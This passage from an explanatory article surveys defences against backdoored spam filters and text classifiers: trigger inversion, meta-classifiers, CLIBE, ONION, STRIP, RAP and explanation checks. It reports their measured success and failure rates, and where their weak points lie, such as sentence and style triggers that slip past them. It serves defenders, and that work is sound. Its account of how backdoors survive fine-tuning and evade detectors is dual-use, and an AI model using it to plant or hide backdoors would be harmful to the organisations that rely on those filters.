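Deleting words from a message can reveal a backdoor that adding words would miss. In the earlier example, a network unit responds only when all six words of a phrase are present. Adding one of those words to spam has no effect, but deleting any one of them from a poisoned message switches the unit off and lowers the ham score. If three of the six words were enough to activate the unit, deleting a single word would change nothing.

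Afane and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training texts and tested two small language models on film reviews and news. The table shows their results averaged over both models and three text collections.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success after SCOUT (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy after SCOUT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.9 | 12.0 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
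| Fixed sentence | 96.6 | 11.9 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Grammatical construction | 76.9 | 32.9 | 71.6 | 72.0 |
| Biblical style | 97.4 | 49.3 | 91.9 | 91.4 |

SCOUT greatly weakened the backdoors that used fixed words but had much less effect on the other two kinds, as expected of a method that scores individual words. The test with a grammatical construction is unrealistic, because a user would probably have rejected models with 72% accuracy anyway.

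Afane and colleagues say that SCOUT did consistently better than the four defences they compared it with, but in 6 of the 24 comparisons with these triggers, another defence left a lower attack success rate. They also tried triggers that fit the subject of the text, such as the word "fever" in descriptions of medical symptoms. Against that word and the name of an invented social network, SCOUT reduced attack success from 69–100% to 25–44%.

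These figures don't show how many poisoned texts SCOUT found or how many good ones it deleted. Because its cut-off is a percentile, some words are always above it, even in untouched data. In a company's mail, these would include words that are good evidence of ham, such as the names of its products, and SCOUT would delete the legitimate messages that contain them. A company can therefore use SCOUT to clean a dataset, but not to find out whether it was poisoned.

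Another difficulty is that spam is usually scarcer than ham. To balance the 2023 training set, SCOUT would keep all 658 messages labelled spam and draw 658 from the 2,895 labelled ham. Only about 17 poisoned messages would remain, which may be too few for the temporary model to learn the trigger.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

A user who has the weights but not the training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. This is called trigger inversion. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the general method, which for a spam filter would work like this. The user collects spam that the filter catches, adds the same unknown text t to every message, and looks for the t that minimises

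L(t) = average of −ln P(ham | message + t)

The user starts with an arbitrary t and uses the gradient to change the numbers that represent it in many small steps, so that L falls. The final numbers usually don't correspond exactly to real words, so the user replaces them with the nearest real words and checks how many messages now pass as ham. If a short text gets nearly all of them through, the filter may have a backdoor.

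An honestly trained filter may fail the same test. Tang and Li's eleven inserted words got all the test spam past unpoisoned filters. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion program, which tended to find words that changed most of the labels on clean models that detected abusive comments. A user should therefore also run the search on an honestly trained filter and treat a phrase as suspicious only if it works much better on the borrowed one.

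Long trigger phrases are harder to reconstruct than single words. Zeng and colleagues planted single-word triggers in 40 BERT models and long phrases, chosen because they are hard to reconstruct, in another 40. PICCOLO identified 95% of the models with single-word triggers but only 70% of those with phrases, and it wrongly flagged one clean model in 40. For some phrases, it recovered only a few words or none. A verse used as a trigger would probably be among the harder cases.

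### Classifiers that recognise backdoored models

A meta-classifier predicts whether a model has a backdoor without searching for the trigger. The defender trains many models, plants backdoors in half of them, and then trains the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. Yan and colleagues used 100 models. They described each layer by the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of its weights, and gave these figures to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. A company could train 100 small spam filters, but it would probably need a new set for each type of network.

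Yan and colleagues compared this method with two trigger-inversion programs, PICCOLO and DBS, on 140 models from a public detection competition. All the models classified text as positive or negative, and half had backdoors.

| Detector | Clean models correctly cleared (%) | Backdoored models found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
| Meta-classifier | 100 | 69 |

The meta-classifier made no mistakes on clean models, but it was tested on only 70 of them. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of clean models would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 70.

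### Triggers without fixed words

Trigger inversion looks for particular words, so it has little to find when the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical construction. CLIBE, the detector that Zeng and colleagues built for these cases, changes the model instead of the text. Suppose it is checking whether a backdoor makes a BERT filter label spam as ham:

1. It collects several hundred texts that the filter confidently labels spam. They can come from a general collection such as Wikipedia articles, or from a chatbot.
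2. It makes small changes to the weights of one layer until the filter labels at most 80 of these texts ham.
3. It runs the changed filter on the remaining texts and records how strongly each one now leans towards ham.

In an honest filter, a change fitted to a few dozen texts affects the others unevenly. In a backdoored filter, the small change may activate the part of the network that normally responds to the trigger, and then nearly all the texts move towards ham by a similar amount. CLIBE measures how similar the amounts are by sorting them into narrow bins and computing the entropy,

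entropy = −Σ (nᵢ/N) ln(nᵢ/N)

where nᵢ is the number of texts in bin i and N is the total. If all the texts fall into one bin, the entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over eight bins, it is 2.08. CLIBE reports a backdoor when the entropy is below 2.0. In one pair of models for detecting abusive comments, the entropy was 1.11 for the backdoored model and 2.89 for the clean one.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on reviews, abusive comments and news. The triggers were writing styles, grammatical constructions and passages written by a language model. Averaged over their 24 tests of backdoors that work on any text, CLIBE found about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean ones. PICCOLO found roughly a quarter of the backdoored models and DBS found 38%, even though the researchers used the cut-offs that worked best for those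 two programs. Poisoning was fairly heavy, at 10% of the training texts. In a separate test with 1% or 2% poisoning, CLIBE found 80% of the backdoored models.

CLIBE and PICCOLO together found 32 of the 40 models whose triggers were long fixed phrases, compared with 28 for PICCOLO alone. CLIBE takes about six minutes to scan a two-label model on a consumer graphics card. But it alters an attention layer, a component of transformers, so it would have to be modified to check an LSTM like the one in the 2023 experiment.

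The researchers then scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. CLIBE flagged three. Two were just below the cut-off and made few errors when the researchers tested them with possible triggers, so they were probably false alarms. One or two false alarms would be expected among 49 clean models.

The third, a BERT model for detecting abusive comments, had an entropy of 1.1. It mislabelled 96% of the test comments when a language model had added a continuation to them. Users had downloaded it more than 190,000 times in a month. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not show that anyone had planted one. Harmless added text might have diluted the abuse. Testing a model without a backdoor, trained for the same task, on the same comments would show how much of the 96%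 was due to this dilution.

### How much a scan can prove

A scan that finds no backdoor is weaker evidence that a model is clean than the detection rates suggest. Yan and colleagues found that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. In one case, changing the intensity reduced a meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

The detectors were also unreliable on backdoors trained in the usual way. PICCOLO detected almost none of them in Yan and colleagues' RoBERTa models for one collection of film reviews, but it detected most of the fixed-trigger backdoors in Zeng and colleagues' BERT models for the same collection. The gap may be partly due to the different models and partly due to the detection cut-off, because Yan and colleagues used PICCOLO as released, while Zeng and colleagues adjusted its cut-off in their main comparison. A company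 with one suspect filter can't adjust the cut-off this way, because it doesn't know which models are backdoored.

Even if a detector works as well as it did in tests, the meaning of its result depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one borrowed filter in 100 has a phrase backdoor, and a scanner finds 70% of these and falsely accuses 2.5% of clean filters, as PICCOLO did with long phrases. After an alarm, the chance of a backdoor is

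(0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.025) ≈ 22%

After a clean scan, it falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The starting figure of 1% is invented, since nobody knows the true one.

An alarm from trigger inversion comes with a candidate phrase, so it is more useful than one would expect from the 22% figure alone. The company can add the phrase to spam messages and check whether the borrowed filter lets them through while a clean filter blocks them. An alarm from a meta-classifier gives the company nothing comparable to test.

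### Checks that need only the filter's answers

A customer of a hosted service can send the model test messages but can't use its gradients or internal values. Kurita and colleagues proposed adding each word in the vocabulary to a sample of messages and measuring how often the label changes. With 17,470 words and 100 spam messages, this takes about 1.7 million queries, or half an hour at 1,000 a second, though a hosted service might charge for them or block them. Li and colleagues add that the method can flag harmless words, because BERT breaks words into pieces and some words share a piece with the real trigger. Like any word-by-word search, it can also miss a trigger made of several words.

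It is easier to explain a verdict on a particular message. LIME, a widely used explanation method, makes many copies of the message with different words deleted and records the filter's spam probability for each. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − w₀ − Σ wⱼzⱼ)²

For each copy z, F(z) is the filter's answer and zⱼ is 1 if the copy keeps word j and 0 otherwise. The factor π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weight wⱼ estimates how much word j raises or lowers the spam probability, so a trigger should have a large weight towards ham.

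Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to poisoned filters trained on SpamAssassin mail. LIME ranked the trigger among the ten most influential words in 97.94% of the poisoned cases. For a message with 200 different words, a random ranking would put the trigger in the top ten only 5% of the time, so LIME clearly responded to the trigger.

An auditor might still not have discovered the trigger. The researchers already knew it and only had to check whether it was on the list. Someone who didn't know it would get ten words per message, most of them harmless, and would have to compare many messages to see which word kept recurring. Before an attack begins, a company without the training data may not have any messages containing the trigger.

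The filter they analysed also differed from the one in the 2023 experiment. They had applied other kinds of poisoning at the same time, so the results don't isolate the effect of the backdoor. The random forest they chose had also already stopped detecting spam. An ordinary acceptance test that checked spam separately would have rejected it, and a trigger makes little difference in a filter that lets spam through anyway. A fairer test would use auditors who don't know the trigger phrase and a backdoored filter that still catches ordinary spam.

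## Watching a filter in use and repairing it

Once an attacker starts using a backdoor, the operator can collect spam that contains the trigger phrase and has reached an inbox, which was not available for checks before deployment.

### Why the catch rate barely moves

Suppose a provider's filter sees a million spam messages a day and catches 95% of them, so that it misses 50,000. A spammer then puts the trigger phrase in 500 of the million. An honest filter would have missed about 25 of those 500, but the backdoored one misses them all. The catch rate becomes

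(1,000,000 − 50,475) / 1,000,000 ≈ 94.95%

which is about 0.05 percentage points lower than before. If each message had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the daily number of missed messages would typically vary by about 220 either way. An extra 475 might just be noticeable under those ideal conditions. Real mail is much less steady, because spammers keep changing what they send. If the catch rate normally moves by 0.2 points from one day to the next, the attack is lost in the noise.

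The provider also can't see the true catch rate, because it learns about missed spam mostly from users who press the "spam" button. If users report one in ten missed messages, the attack raises the number of reports from 5,000 a day to about 5,050.

### Grouping the reports by phrase

The same reports are much more useful if the provider counts the phrases in them. The total number of reports has risen by 1%, but about 50 of the day's reports contain the same six-word phrase, which may not have appeared in any report the day before.

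Ordinary spam campaigns repeat phrases too, so the provider should also check how often each phrase appears in the spam that the filter caught. A campaign of 10,000 messages that the filter catches at the usual rate would also produce 500 missed messages and about 50 reports, but the spam folder would hold 9,500 more copies of its phrase. A backdoor's trigger phrase would appear there rarely or not at all. A new campaign that evades the filter with well-chosen words, without a backdoor, would look much the same at this stage, and the provider would want to block it too.

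To find out which words are responsible, the provider can delete words from a reported message and see whether the filter then labels it spam. With 5,000 reports of 200 words each, deleting one word at a time takes a million runs of the filter, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. Also deleting several adjacent words at once would help find a trigger that still works when one word is missing. If removing a phrase makes the filter label the message spam, the provider should repeat the test on an independently trained filter, since a filter without a backdoor may also give the phrase some weight.

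Grouping won't find a trigger that is a writing style, because the messages need not share any words. It also won't find a trigger phrase that a spammer uses only once, for example to get a fraudulent invoice to one company, because there are no other messages to group with it.

### Running another filter alongside

An operator can also run a second, independently trained filter on the same mail and record every message that only the second filter blocks. Judging by the clean models in the 2023 experiment, this would catch about 88% of the spam that ends with the verse and 75% of the spam that ends with the Pascal quotation. The record would also include most of the legitimate mail that the second filter wrongly blocks.

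*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors in models that write text by using disagreement between a small model and a larger one. Some systems already save time by having the small model draft the next few words for the larger model to accept or reject. A trigger makes the larger model write something the small model didn't predict, so the larger model rejects more of the draft. This rise in rejections shrinks or reverses if the small model has learned the same behaviour. For spam filters, this means the comparison filter shouldn't share a training corpus or a pre-trained model with the one it is checking.

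Most false alarms in the *SpecGuard* tests came from very short answers, with a median length of 2 tokens, compared with 113 for all answers. A spam filter's whole answer is one label, so the method in its current form would probably not work well for spam filters. Comparing the two filters' labels or scores is simpler.

### ONION: deleting words that don't belong

Other defences examine each message as it arrives. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted trigger usually makes a text less natural. They measure this by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. ONION works as follows:

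1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. The defender removes word i, computes the new perplexity pᵢ, and gives the word a suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. This is repeated for every word.
3. The defender deletes all words with a score above a cut-off and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues use clean texts to set the cut-off as low as they can without hurting accuracy. In one film-review sentence, ONION deleted the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

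In tests on an LSTM and on BERT, with film reviews, offensive posts and news, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. Among 912 film-review sentences with rare-word triggers, ONION failed to delete the trigger from 222, and the attack worked on all of them. It worked on 18% of the other 690. Part of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since the model got about 9% of clean sentences wrong.

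When the trigger was a whole sentence, the average reduction was only 38 points, and between 37% and 77% of the attacks still worked. This method, like BFClass, has few odd words to detect in a fluent sentence.

### STRIP: mixing the message with others

STRIP relies on the strength of the backdoor. If a phrase forces the label "ham" whatever else a message says, the label should survive heavy damage to the rest of the message. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted the method from images to text:

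1. Make 100 copies of the incoming message.
2. In each copy, replace 70% of the words, chosen at random, with the most distinctive words of another text.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and compute the average entropy of its answers.
4. Treat the message as triggered if the entropy is below a cut-off.

For a spam filter that gives copy n the probability pₙ of being ham, the entropy is

H = (1/100) Σ [−pₙ log₂ pₙ − (1 − pₙ) log₂(1 − pₙ)]

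A copy with a 50% chance of being ham contributes 1 to the sum, and a copy with a 99% chance contributes 0.08. The formula measures how uncertain the filter's prediction is for each copy. The sum would therefore also be low for a clean message if the filter labelled half its copies ham and half spam, all with high confidence, although such a message is the opposite of what the method is meant to detect.

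The defender sets the cut-off from clean texts by deciding what share of them may raise a false alarm. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, the results were:

| Clean reviews wrongly flagged | Triggered reviews missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 2.05% |
| 1% | 7.10% |
| 0.5% | 19.9% |

These figures come from a version that takes replacement words only from reviews with the opposite label. When the words came from both kinds of review, the method missed 24% at the 1% setting. A spam filter's operator would therefore mix words from spam into a message labelled ham.

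The trigger in this test was seven separate words in a 100-word text. Replacing 70% of the words leaves two of the seven on average, which seems to have been enough to activate the backdoor. A six-word phrase that worked only when complete would survive intact in fewer than one copy in a thousand, so STRIP would have almost nothing to detect.

### RAP: adding one word

Yang and colleagues first confirmed that the rest of a text matters very little to a strong backdoor. When they put a trigger word into strings of random words, two backdoored review classifiers gave more than 99.5% of the strings the attacker's label. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this result as the basis of a test that needs much less computation.

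The defender picks a rare word and changes only the numbers that represent it inside the model. The aim is for the word, when placed at the start of an ordinary ham message, to lower the probability of ham by a moderate amount. With d for that drop, the defender minimises the average of

max(0, c_low − d) + max(0, d − c_up)

over clean ham messages. The first term is positive if the drop is too small, for example less than 0.1, and the second if it is too large. The rest of the model stays the same, so messages without the rare word get the same scores as before.

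When a new message passes as ham, the defender adds the rare word and runs the filter again. A drop in the ham probability from 0.97 to 0.80 would be normal. If the probability stays at 0.99, something in the message is keeping it high, and the defender flags the message. As with STRIP, the defender uses clean messages to set the cut-off.

Yang and colleagues compared all three methods on BERT. They set each method to flag 1% of clean texts, but the actual share was between 0.7% and 1.6%. The table gives the percentage of triggered texts that each method missed, as a range over the collections tested.

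| Trigger and task | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, reviews | 1 to 31 | 99 to 100 | 0 to 1.4 |
| Fixed sentence, abusive posts | 30 to 83 | 94 to 99 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Rare word, reviews | 1 to 48 | 3 to 8 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Rare word, abusive posts | 11 to 88 | 27 to 56 | 0 to 10 |

ONION did worse on sentences than in its own paper, perhaps because the strict limit on false alarms allowed it to delete fewer words. It had trouble with abusive posts because insults are often rare words. ONION deleted some of them along with the triggers, which made the offensive posts look inoffensive. Spam is full of odd spellings and product names that a language model would also assign low probability to, and deleting those could help spam get through.

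STRIP performed poorly because Yang and colleagues inserted only one trigger per text, and the random replacement often destroyed it. RAP clearly performed best of the three. But these results come from Yang and colleagues, who designed RAP and acknowledge that attackers who know about it may find ways around it. None of the three papers tested a spam filter.

The methods also differ in the access and computation they require. ONION needs only the message and a language model, so even a customer of a hosted filter could use it. STRIP needs the filter's probabilities, and RAP needs its weights. For a 200-word message, RAP takes two runs of the filter, STRIP takes 101, and ONION takes one run of the filter and 201 of GPT-2.

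### Later methods

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) presents a defense that looks for words that contribute unusually strongly to the classifier's answer, whereas ONION looks for words that make the text improbable. On models that already had a backdoor, the defense reduced attack success by 48 percentage points on average, 4 points more than ONION, and was about three times as fast. ONION took 1.52 seconds per text on average, so a million messages would take one machine about 18 days.

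The 2023 paper also reports that ONION could not defend long film reviews at all, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it missed only 7% to 8% of rare-word triggers in the same collection. The number of inserted words or the choice of cut-off may explain the difference. An operator considering ONION should test it on their own mail.

Newer work concerns large language models that classify text and explain their answers. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then check whether the summary has anything to do with the text. Their score is

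drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the text. Clause similarity compares the summary with the clause in the text it most resembles. If a backdoored model labelled a loan advertisement as ham and called it "a routine update from a colleague", few of those words would occur in the advertisement and the drift would be high.

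Liu and Zou tested two models with seven billion weights on reviews, questions, abusive comments and news. They used 256 clean texts to set a cut-off meant to flag at most 5% of clean texts. In most tests fewer than 2% of the attacks got past the check, and it flagged no more than 3.7% of clean texts. The worst result was on news, where half of the attacks with one kind of trigger succeeded against one model. ONION often let through more than 90% of the attacks on the same models.

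An attacker who prepares for the explanation check can make it much less reliable. The check also can't work on an LSTM or BERT filter that returns only a label or a score, so it is relevant mainly to organisations that use a chat model to sort their mail.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate does to legitimate mail

Suppose the provider in the earlier example also handles a million legitimate messages a day, and holds back every message that RAP flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, the daily result is

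legitimate messages held back = 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

triggered spam held back = 500 × 0.99 = 495

share of these alarms that are correct = 495 / 10,495 ≈ 4.7%

The extra check delays about 20 legitimate messages for every spam message it stops. Before the attack starts, every alarm is false. The proportions are the same at a company that receives 2,000 legitimate messages and one triggered message a day, and someone there would have to read about 21 held messages a day. The filters in the 2023 experiment already blocked roughly 1% of legitimate mail, so the check would about double the number of legitimate messages that don't arrive.

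Lowering the false-alarm rate means missing more triggers. In the STRIP table, reducing that rate from 3% to 0.5% raises the share of missed triggers from 2% to 20%.

It is better to deliver the flagged messages and group them by phrase. The 495 correctly flagged messages share a sentence, while the 10,000 false alarms will have little in common apart from ordinary footers and greetings. A person can then read a short list of repeated phrases instead of 10,495 messages. However, the first messages containing the trigger still reach their recipients.

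### Checks that don't read the text

The trigger phrase has no effect on a check that doesn't use the text classifier, such as a list of known bad senders or links. For illustration, suppose a sender check stopped 70% of the 500 triggered messages and a link check stopped half of the rest. Then 75 would reach an inbox.

Sender checks fail when the spammer uses a real supplier's hijacked account, because the message comes from the supplier's own domain. They are also weak against a new sender with no history. Link checks can't help with a message that has no link, such as a request to pay an invoice into a different bank account.

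The way a system combines its checks can also make them less independent. In the naive Bayes example, the trigger phrase added 12.6 to the log-odds of ham. If the system adds up its evidence and a suspicious link subtracts 5, the phrase outweighs the link. The link check should therefore be able to block or quarantine a message by itself. Sender reputation also isn't independent if the system calculates it from the classifier's verdicts, because every triggered message then counts as good mail and improves the spammer's reputation.

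### Repairing the filter

Once the operator knows the phrase, the quickest repair is to delete it from incoming mail before the classifier processes it. In Qi and colleagues' breakdown of the film reviews, the attack succeeded every time with the trigger in place and only 18% of the time without it, which suggests that this repair would work. The recipient can still get the original message. However, the backdoor remains in the weights, and the attacker may have planted another phrase that nobody has found.

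Retraining from scratch on trusted mail is the most convincing permanent repair. The operator has to start with fresh weights or a trusted pre-trained model, and can safely reuse the old training mail only after someone has found and corrected the poisoned messages. Even a clean filter misses some spam that contains the trigger phrase, so the retraining hasn't necessarily failed if a few such messages still get through.

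Fine-tuning needs less data, but it is an unreliable way to remove an unknown backdoor. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, write that further fine-tuning can easily erase backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning. The tests by Qi and colleagues point the other way. They measured attack success on BERT before and after fine-tuning it on clean training data:

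| Trigger | Film reviews (%) | Offensive posts (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 99.4 | 100 → 94.2 |
| Common words | 93.3 → 65.6 | 98.9 → 96.0 | 100 → 94.4 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 → 99.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.9 |

The fixed sentence hardly weakened. Yang and colleagues likewise found that sentence triggers still worked 96% to 100% of the time after a user had fine-tuned the model on a different clean collection. In the earlier tests on Enron mail, single-word backdoors in spam filters sometimes weakened much more, but those tests didn't include a sentence trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove a trigger like the verse.

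Fine-tuning is more promising when the operator knows the phrase and can include it in the new data with correct labels. The naive Bayes mailbox shows why. Its 30 poisoned messages made each word of the phrase 8.2 times as likely in ham as in spam. If the operator adds eight spam messages that contain the phrase and are labelled spam, the ratio becomes

(31/1,032) ÷ (9/280) ≈ 0.93

and the phrase hardly matters any more. Eight are enough because spam is the smaller class. With 30, the phrase would become fairly strong evidence of spam, and people who quote Pascal in their signatures might find their mail blocked. A filter that regularly retrains on reported spam could thus repair itself soon after an attack began. A neural network may need more examples.

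Pruning removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean mail, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. The unit h = max(0, n − 5) from the earlier example would be among the first removed. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-tuning the model after pruning and called the combination fine-pruning. Zhou and colleagues list it as a known defence against backdoors in several language models, including one that completes computer code, but their list gives no success rates. The case for pruning a spam filter is therefore mostly theoretical. Pruning can also remove a neuron that recognises a rare but real kind of spam, since that neuron is inactive most of the time too.

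An operator who doesn't trust the filter's weights can replace the filter instead of repairing it. This helps only if the replacement comes from a different source or is an older version that predates the poisoning. The operator should save the triggered messages and test the replacement on them before switching.

### A procedure for a small organisation

A small organisation that buys or downloads a filter can't run all of these methods. One person with some technical skill can carry out the following steps. Their order, the sample sizes and the waiting times are matters of judgement.

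1. Record what arrived. Keep the file's hash, the publisher's signature and whatever the supplier will say about the training data. The mathematics of hashes and signatures supports this step, but only as protection against later changes.
2. Test the filter on the organisation's own recent mail, and count errors on spam and ham separately. This would have exposed several of the badly made backdoored filters in Kurita and colleagues' tests. The 2023 experiment shows that a well-made one would pass.
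3. Take 100 spam messages that the filter blocks, and add a few dozen likely endings to each, such as well-known quotations, mottoes and confidentiality notices. Do the same with an unrelated filter. An ending that gets nearly everything past the new filter and little past the other is a strong warning, because the clean models in the 2023 experiment responded much less to both phrases. The choice of endings is guesswork, and a clean result means little.
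4. If the supplier provides the training mail, search it for repeated phrases that occur only in ham. If it provides only the weights, run a trigger-inversion scan where one exists for that type of model. Published tests support both checks, though most used reviews and news instead of email.
5. Run the new filter beside the old one for about a month before relying on it, and read the messages on which they disagree. The clean models' results support the comparison. A month is an arbitrary period, and the attacker may not have started yet.
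6. Keep the sender and link checks separate from the filter, with the power to quarantine a message whatever the filter's score. This follows from the way scores add up, and no experiment cited above has tested it on a backdoored filter.
7. Give staff an easy way to report missed spam, and search the reports for shared phrases every week. The arithmetic favours this over watching the catch rate, but it is slow on a small scale. If five triggered messages arrive each week and staff report one in five, three matching reports will take about three weeks. Someone should look into the phrase as soon as two reports match.
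8. Prepare the repair in advance. Keep the previous filter ready to use, along with a collection of mail whose labels someone trustworthy has checked, and make sure that the mail system can delete a given phrase before classification. Qi and colleagues' results support deletion as a stopgap. A customer of a hosted service can't change the model, so the contract should say how quickly the provider must investigate a suspicious phrase and whether the customer may move its mail elsewhere in the meantime.
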